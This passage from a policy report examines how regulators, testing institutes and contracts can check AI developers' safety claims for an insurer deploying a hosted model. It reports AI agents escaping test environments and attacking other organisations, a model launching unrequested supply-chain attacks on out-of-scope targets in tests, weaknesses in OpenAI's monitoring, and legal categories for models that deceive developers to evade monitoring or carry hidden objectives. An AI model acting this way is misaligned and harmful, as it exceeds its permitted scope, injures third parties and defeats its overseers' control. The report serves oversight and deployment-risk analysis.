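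In the autumn the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents of theirs that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. It did so on the advice of the scientific panel, which Virkkunen convened on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports a further round of questions in early November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to the technology site KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

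On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. After four months of enforcement, the Commission therefore had the companies' accounts of the incidents but had published no findings of its own.

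### Incident reports in the EU

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without being asked. Under the Code of Practice, the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days after the developer learns of it.

Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's incidents before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But by November, Virkkunen acknowledged that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

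The five-day deadline does not help if the developer hasn't noticed the breach, so a lack of incident reports is only as reassuring as the developer's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system that summer.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

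The second argument probably has a firmer basis in the text, because Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. A company could reply that the exemption protects work on a model it has not released, or that the attack on Hugging Face happened in July, before the Commission had the power to impose fines. If companies won with that exemption argument, the AI Office would have much less authority to ask how a model behaved before release, when much of the safety testing happens.

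### Inspecting the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It needs one of two grounds:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

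On the first ground, the AI Office has to ask questions before it tests. On the second, it could go straight to the model.

Before August 2026, European officials depended on developers to volunteer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

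*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's detailed rules on access. The Commission may request an API, the source code, the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer gives its employees. Its testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission must specify the means of access and the deadline in its request, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

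The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the tests as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could use the logged prompts to train its model to do well on them next time.

On paper, this is more access than any of OpenAI's four embedded assessors has. Officials with enough staff and computing power could use most of the white-box methods, such as probes and fine-tuning. The regulation's list does not mention training data, but the Commission could ask for information about it under Article 91. Even with all this access, officials could only show that a hidden objective was less likely, not rule one out.

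The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert. But the people with the most experience of advanced models often work with the companies that make them, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. Developers can object to an expert.

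The model's provider, normally the developer, must give officials access, but a cloud company that only hosts the model has no such duty. Under an arrangement like AWS Bedrock's, the developer cannot enter the accounts where the host runs the model. Officials could therefore confirm which weights are on the developer's own servers without learning which model answers the insurer's policyholders.

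National authorities supervise most AI systems built by companies other than the model's developer. *Article 74* allows these authorities to see the source code of a high-risk system only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. If the insurer's assistant became high-risk, the national authority would examine the insurer's application first, and the insurer would be responsible for a model whose internals it cannot inspect.

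### Fines and emergency measures

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The Commission can fine a developer for giving misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, without proving that the model is unsafe.

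Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, but the total can't exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

In urgent cases, where a developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The insurer could lose access to the model it uses at short notice, without having seen any of the evidence.

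### What the Commission can tell deployers

Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). A later paragraph of Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but deployers have no equivalent right.

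Under the implementing regulation, only the developer under investigation gets access to the case file, and only a limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see unredacted documents. The Commission can disclose other information if it decides that the information is not confidential or that an overriding interest justifies releasing it, but it must first give the company a chance to object.

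As a downstream provider, the insurer can have some influence on an investigation. If its complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, the Commission must let the insurer give its views before deciding to close the proceedings. This does not entitle the insurer to read the developer's answers. It may eventually learn that the developer broke a rule, but not which test revealed the problem or whether the problem affects claims work.

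### California's incident reports

Under California's SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
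- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Goyal and colleagues argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from behaviour outside an evaluation. The first three categories do seem to exclude it, since later reports on the EU inquiry mention no deaths or injuries, and no damage on the scale that SB 53 requires for a catastrophe.

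The fourth category is less clear. SB 53 excludes only deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability. California could argue that the exclusion does not cover such a test, but it would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues are therefore probably right about the result, but it does not follow solely from the attack having begun in an evaluation.

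The AI Office in Brussels thus learned of the incident, but OpenAI probably did not have to report it to its home state. New York's shorter deadline, which starts in January 2027, will apply only to incidents that meet that law's definition.

Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models, so the office receives only the developer's account. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary, but the insurer probably won't be able to tell from it whether its supplier had an incident.

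Seth and Sankarapu note that SB 1047, a stronger California bill that was vetoed before SB 53, would have required safety determinations by third parties and a way to shut models down. A developer that files a false report under SB 53 still takes a legal risk, because the law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Seth and Sankarapu say that it dropped these penalties, which is incorrect.

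### Audits by law and by agreement

Illinois has gone further than California on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315. How much the audits establish will depend on the auditors' access and on whether they test models or only compare a developer's procedures with its written policies. An auditor who only compares procedures with policies could confirm that a developer ran its planned tests without learning whether the tests were any good.

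California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, lets the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405, from the same year, creates a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill gives state officials access to a model, so the public would still depend on the private auditors' work.

Goyal and colleagues mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of the most advanced AI companies. Until Congress passes such a law, the main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. According to the Associated Press, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so no authority can use it to demand a test result. Even the assessors in the embedded assessments that OpenAI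 linked to the accord get their access through agreements with the company.

### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. No statute gives either institute a right to a developer's weights or unreleased models. Access depends heavily on the relationship with each company. In May, for example, the Commission had difficulty getting access to Mythos, which the British institute had already tested.

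According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, both institutes tested OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and examined its safeguards. At least one outside evaluator could use a version without filters or without training to refuse harmful requests, and the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. The comparison does not specify which evaluator received what, so these are upper limits on the access either institute had.

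Anthropic gave the British institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute looked for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, and changed features of the test environment to see which affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic said outside evaluators used an API that did not retain their content. The European Commission can order a similar protection, but the institutes have to negotiate it.

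The comparison found no mention of outside safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Google DeepMind and xAI reported outside tests but did not name the testers. Much of this information comes from the companies' own answers to a survey.

In 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released, the British institute tested a version of it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect hacking requests, switched off. The Next Web reported that Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute with this access can verify for itself that a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. But it cannot predict from the result what a customer would see with the classifiers on, and without the weights or attestation it cannot confirm that a host later serves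 the version it tested.

What deployers learn from outside testing depends on the evaluator's agreement with the developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI let evaluators publish without its approval only if they ran their tests independently on the released model. A confidentiality agreement covered tests before release, so evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish those results, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its system card. The insurer can use a published finding as independent evidence about the model, but it can't assume that an institute found no problems just because it published nothing.

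### Powers and their use

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Authority and power | Access level | Use so far | What becomes public | Can it verify a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office: documentation, incident reports and Article 91 requests | Outside-the-box | Requests since late August; replies from OpenAI and Anthropic under review | At most, summaries of Model Reports and findings the Commission chooses to release | **No**; it receives the developer's account, backed by fines for false answers |
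| EU AI Office: Article 92 evaluations | Up to white-box, with employee-level access | None announced | No automatic publication of evidence | **Yes**, for many claims about the model, but perhaps not for a copy on another company's servers |
| EU national authorities: Article 74 | Source code of high-risk systems, as a last resort | Most high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Confidentiality rules apply | **Partly**, for the finished system |
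| California Office of Emergency Services: SB 53 | Limited outside-the-box information | Reporting duties in force since January 2026 | Anonymous annual summaries from 2027 | **No** |
| Illinois: SB 315 audits | Depends on the auditor's access | Audits start in 2028 | Nothing before 2028 | **Possibly**, through the auditors |
| White House Accord | Whatever a company grants its auditor | OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to it | Depends on each agreement | **No**; any checking is by private assessors |
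| UK AI Security Institute | Black-box, sometimes without safeguards, by agreement | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in 2026 | Selected findings | **Yes**, for some capabilities and safeguards |
| US CAISI | By agreement with the developer | Tests of GPT-5 in 2025 | Selected findings, some in system cards | **Yes**, for some capabilities and safeguards |

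## Contract terms, and what to do when information is missing

The insurer sees little of what regulators learn and has a legal right to few test results, so it has to negotiate for anything more. A contract clause helps only if the insurer could notice a breach and would then have a worthwhile remedy. Many standard clauses fail to meet one of these conditions.

The insurer buys its model through a cloud company, so the contractual promises have to come from that company, which can safely promise only what the developer has promised it. Developers' published terms show where these negotiations start.

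### A named model for a minimum period

The insurer should ask the host to name one snapshot in the contract and serve it until a stated date. This would make version pinning an obligation for the host and leave time to test a replacement.

Standard notice periods can be short. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. What looks like an older copy of the page promised six months' notice and guaranteed each model for at least a year from launch. The insurer should therefore write the notice period into its contract instead of relying on a web page.

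A host can give less notice of a model's retirement than the developer does. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may change this period for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to match the developers' schedules. The insurer's test plan has about 5,100 questions and conversations. If each person can check 20 an hour, three people working 35 hours a week would need almost two and a half weeks, so 14 days would not be enough.

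A model may become unavailable before the date set in a contract. An automated summary in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, part of an archive of online contracts, describes terms that let Anthropic suspend its service for security, legal or supplier-related reasons while customers bear the losses. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

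The insurer therefore needs a second model that it has already tested, or enough staff to answer policyholders without the assistant. In *Deprecation commitments*, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, but that does not oblige it to keep serving them.

### Notice of changes

The filters, system prompts and routing around a snapshot can change while its name stays the same, so the insurer also needs notice of these changes. Under OpenAI's online agreement for business customers, the company notifies a customer if an update "materially reduces" the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and must give 30 days' notice to do so. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* records the same window in August 2026.

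This wording could miss the changes that matter most to the insurer. For example, an update that made the model more willing to reveal the contents of a file would not reduce the model's functionality. Five business days is also too short to tell whether an update has caused harm. A customer that leaves may have to pay the rest of any minimum spending commitment immediately, unless it terminates for cause.

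A stronger clause would list the components it covers: weights, numerical precision, filters, system prompts and routing. It would also let the insurer keep the old configuration while it tests the new one. The insurer would still have to monitor the model's answers to detect a breach.

### Test results, incidents and audits

Access to test results under a confidentiality agreement would help the insurer find gaps and selective reporting in the system card. The insurer should ask for specific results, such as those on prompt injection through function-calling, which OpenAI no longer reports for its newest model. The contract clause granting access should require the developer to state which model snapshot was tested, which safeguards were in place and how many runs were done.

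Standard terms offer evidence about security instead. On written request, OpenAI gives a customer an independent auditor's report on its security policies and controls, at most once a year. Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. These reports can help show whether a developer protects customers' data from intruders, but not whether its model mixes up two people's files.

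A confidentiality clause can also make the results hard to use. OpenAI's customers may share its confidential information only with affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need it, or with others where the law requires. If the same rule covered safety results, the insurer could not share them with its regulator unless the law required it. The contract should name the regulator and any outside testers as permitted recipients.

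The right to audit is similarly narrow. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* allows inspections at the customer's expense, but only as far as necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles customer data as agreed. Even if the right were wider, the insurer would need specialists to use it. A right to receive outside evaluators' reports, with a list of any redactions, would cost less, and the insurer would probably learn more from them.

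A clause requiring notice of incidents would let the insurer act on faults the developer or host already knows about. OpenAI's addendum covers breaches of personal data, but the insurer would also want to hear about failures elsewhere that its assistant might share, such as another company's chatbot revealing customers' files. If the contract does not define "incident", the supplier can decide that a particular failure does not count. The clause also gives no protection against failures the supplier has not noticed.

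### Permission to test

The insurer needs written permission for security tests, and also for benchmarking, which some terms restrict. OpenAI's standard agreement prohibits customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". An employee who hides an instruction in a test invoice to see whether the model obeys it could arguably break this rule. OpenAI may suspend a customer for breaking its terms. The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, but it doesn't protect a customer that breaches these restrictions.

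The host's permission should cover the kinds of attack, the accounts and the dates, and allow the insurer to share the results. Permission to attack only a test service with different filters could be worthless, so the insurer should insist on testing the configuration that its policyholders use.

### What bargaining power buys

The US government has negotiated changes to OpenAI's standard agreement. The table compares the online terms with the version marked as approved in April 2026 by the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency.

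| Subject | Online terms | Federal terms |
|---|---|---|
| An update that materially reduces the service | Notice and a right to leave | No effect on the government without its consent |
| Weaker security measures | Right to leave within five business days of the update | Right to leave within five business days of learning of the update |
| A service that OpenAI discontinues | Fees generally non-refundable | Refund for the unused part |
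| Whether outputs suit the customer's use | Customer's sole responsibility | Customer's sole responsibility |
| Audit reports | Security only | Security only |
| Limit on OpenAI's total liability | Normally the previous 12 months' fees | The same, with added exceptions such as fraud and injuries caused by negligence |

Under the online terms, a customer that learns of weaker security two weeks after the update has already lost its right to leave. The federal version fixes this and gives the government more control over changes, but it contains no right to safety test results. Anthropic gives American public buyers some stability too, by attaching the data processing addendum in force when the order starts.

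In both versions of its agreement, OpenAI warrants that the service will materially match its documentation. In the federal version, this means any documentation OpenAI gives the customer or publishes. A customer could argue that this includes the system card, but OpenAI could reply that a test score is not a promise of future performance. The insurer would be safer if the order form stated the required performance. Under the federal terms, the order form takes precedence over the other documents, while conditions in a customer's own purchase order have no effect.

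Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, once had a much stronger position. Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's October 2023 description of a Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. The two companies had set capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or later deployment. Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) describes another revision in April 2026. The 2023 description is therefore evidence of what a large partner could obtain then, but the board may no longer operate.

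An ordinary insurer cannot expect its own seat on such a board. It could join other insurers in asking a host for the same clauses, or choose a smaller supplier that needs its business more.

### What the insurer should tell the developer

Developers also need information from deployers, particularly when developers can't see prompts and answers because a host prevents it. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations. The insurer would see about one case every five months, while 50 similar companies would see about ten a month between them. If they all reported their cases, the developer could recognise a pattern that no single company could see.

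Existing terms require customers to report some information to developers. OpenAI's customers must promptly report unauthorised access to their accounts. Under an addendum for its federal cloud service, customers must monitor content and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in severe abuse. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to answer reasonable questions about their identity and how they use the service. These duties mainly help developers police misuse, so an insurer that found an error that looked harmless but was dangerous might have no duty to report it.

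The insurer should volunteer three kinds of information:

- **Failures.** A useful report gives the snapshot, the settings, the prompt and how often the failure occurred in repeated attempts. The insurer should reproduce the failure with invented customer details before sharing it.
- **Intended use.** If the developer knows that the assistant reads medical invoices, it can warn the insurer about relevant weaknesses or add such documents to its tests.
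- **Modifications.** The developer needs to know about fine-tuning, new tools and disabled filters, because its own results may no longer apply.

The host has to provide a channel for these reports and pass them on. The insurer should also settle who may use the reports, since OpenAI's terms allow the company to use customers' feedback without restriction.

### Who should carry the burden

One argument for testing by developers is that they can find a shared fault once, while thousands of deployers would each have to look for it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop, gives model providers the main responsibility for safety evaluations and gives a secondary role to companies that adapt models or build applications. But developers do not always give deployers the help they need. The Center for American Progress's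 *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* found that none of six large developers had adopted its recommendations, which included better documentation for deployers.

Supporters of rules for deployers answer that only deployers know how people will use the system. In a 2025 paper on companies that modify models, Williams and colleagues accept that upstream developers cannot predict every modification. But they still expect rules on upstream developers to be necessary, because downstream companies are numerous and may lack the information to find and reduce risks. They would add duties for downstream companies whose changes could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

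A rule for deployers can also change what developers do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study this effect. In the game, a developer first chooses how safe to make a general-purpose model, then an application company can make it safer, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

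An example with invented numbers shows how a weak rule can backfire. Suppose that safer products earn more, the companies share revenue equally, and each company's profit is:

profit = final level of safety − (its own contribution to safety)²

Without rules, each company contributes 0.5, since the cost of contributing more would exceed the extra revenue.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Application company's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
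|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and the final product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When the rule covers only the final product, the developer can stop investing in safety because the application company has to make up the difference. The application company accepts this because a profit of 0.09 is better than none. The product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. When both companies have to meet suitable minimums, safety rises and both earn more.

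Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect is possible in many settings, provided that, without the rule, the developer would have invested something in safety and the application company would have made a profit. In one of their simulations with three application companies, a rule on those companies alone made two of the three products less safe. One of the researchers explains in Fast Company Middle East that a "weak" rule requires no more safety than the companies would have reached anyway, and acknowledges that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

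In the model, safety is a single quantity that either company can increase. This fits some failures better than others. If an AI handles files carelessly, the insurer can compensate by restricting its access to the database, but the insurer cannot remove a hidden objective. The model also assumes that the regulator can enforce its minimums, which is difficult if nobody can verify the level of safety.

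Both arguments apply to the Epic sepsis models. The first version relied on antibiotic prescriptions, a fault Epic could have corrected once for hundreds of hospitals. But Epic could not have chosen one alert threshold for all of them, so each hospital had to find its own.

The case therefore supports having developers test for faults that every customer would inherit, and deployers test what depends on their own data, settings and users. The case does not demonstrate the backfiring effect, since there is no evidence that a rule for hospitals caused Epic to test less. Laufer and colleagues give a separate reason to put duties on both parties, but so far that reason is based on a model, not on observed behaviour.

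### When a claim cannot be verified

If tests and contracts leave a claim unverified, the insurer can ask what would happen if the claim were false. The insurer should take the following steps in order, and stop when the remaining harm would be acceptable even if the claim were false.

1. **Narrow the system's permissions.** The assistant can have read-only access to one customer's file, with no power to send messages or approve payments. This limits the harm whatever the cause of the failure. In OpenAI's *Service terms*, the company makes users of its agentic features responsible for setting appropriate limits and reviewing actions. OpenAI's federal cloud terms require chat applications to stick to particular topics or draw on trusted documents.

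2. **Add human review.** This works best where an error is visible and staff can stop it in time. Checking all 200,000 monthly conversations for one minute each would take about 3,300 hours, or 24 full-time employees. Checking the 2 per cent with the most serious consequences would take about 67 hours. The reviewer has to see the policyholder's file, since an answer about the wrong person can look perfectly sensible.

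3. **Change the supplier or host.** This helps if another company can provide the missing evidence, such as attestation of the weights or results for a named snapshot. A better reputation alone is a weak reason to switch, and the insurer would have to repeat its own tests.

4. **Use open weights.** The insurer would gain a fixed version and access to the model's internals, but lose the host's filters and monitoring. Partnership on AI's workshop report cites the suggestion that open models should face stricter evaluation because fewer safeguards are available after release.

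5. **Do not deploy.** This is the right choice if a false claim could cause serious harm and none of the other steps would prevent it. The insurer may still be able to use the model for a less sensitive task.

The insurer can skip a step that would not help. For example, a human reviewer could not detect a hidden objective from a model's ordinary answers, and open weights would not prove that the model has no hidden objective.

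### The insurer's decision

Suppose the host agrees to name the snapshot, serve it for a year, give 90 days' notice of retirement and allow security tests. It refuses to give notice of filter changes or to obtain the developer's unpublished test results. In the first round of tests, the assistant reveals another customer's file in one conversation because two customers share a name. The insurer changes the database to release only the logged-in customer's file, then repeats the tests with new conversations.

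| Claim | Evidence | What remains unknown | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes the correct clause at least 95 per cent of the time | 16 errors in 630 questions, below the limit of 22 | Accuracy on rare questions and new policies | Launch it for coverage questions; retest when policies change |
| The assistant never shows one customer another's file | No leaks in the new tests; a software audit of the database rules found no fault | Leaks too rare for the tests and faults that the audit missed | Keep the database rule and review a sample of conversations each month |
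| The model that answers is the one in the system card | The host names the snapshot in the contract; regular comparisons show no change | Whether the developer's results came from that snapshot, and which weights the host runs | Rely on the insurer's own tests; suspend the assistant if monitoring finds an important change |
| The model has no hidden objective | The insurer's tests found no sign of one, but this is weak evidence | Whether it has one | Allow read-only access to one file and no independent actions |

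The insurer launches the assistant to explain what policies cover, while staff handle complaints and urgent medical questions. The insurer rejects a proposal to let the assistant recommend whether to pay claims, because a wrong recommendation could delay someone's treatment, and employees who had come to trust the assistant might approve it without checking. Restricting access to the database would not prevent that harm.
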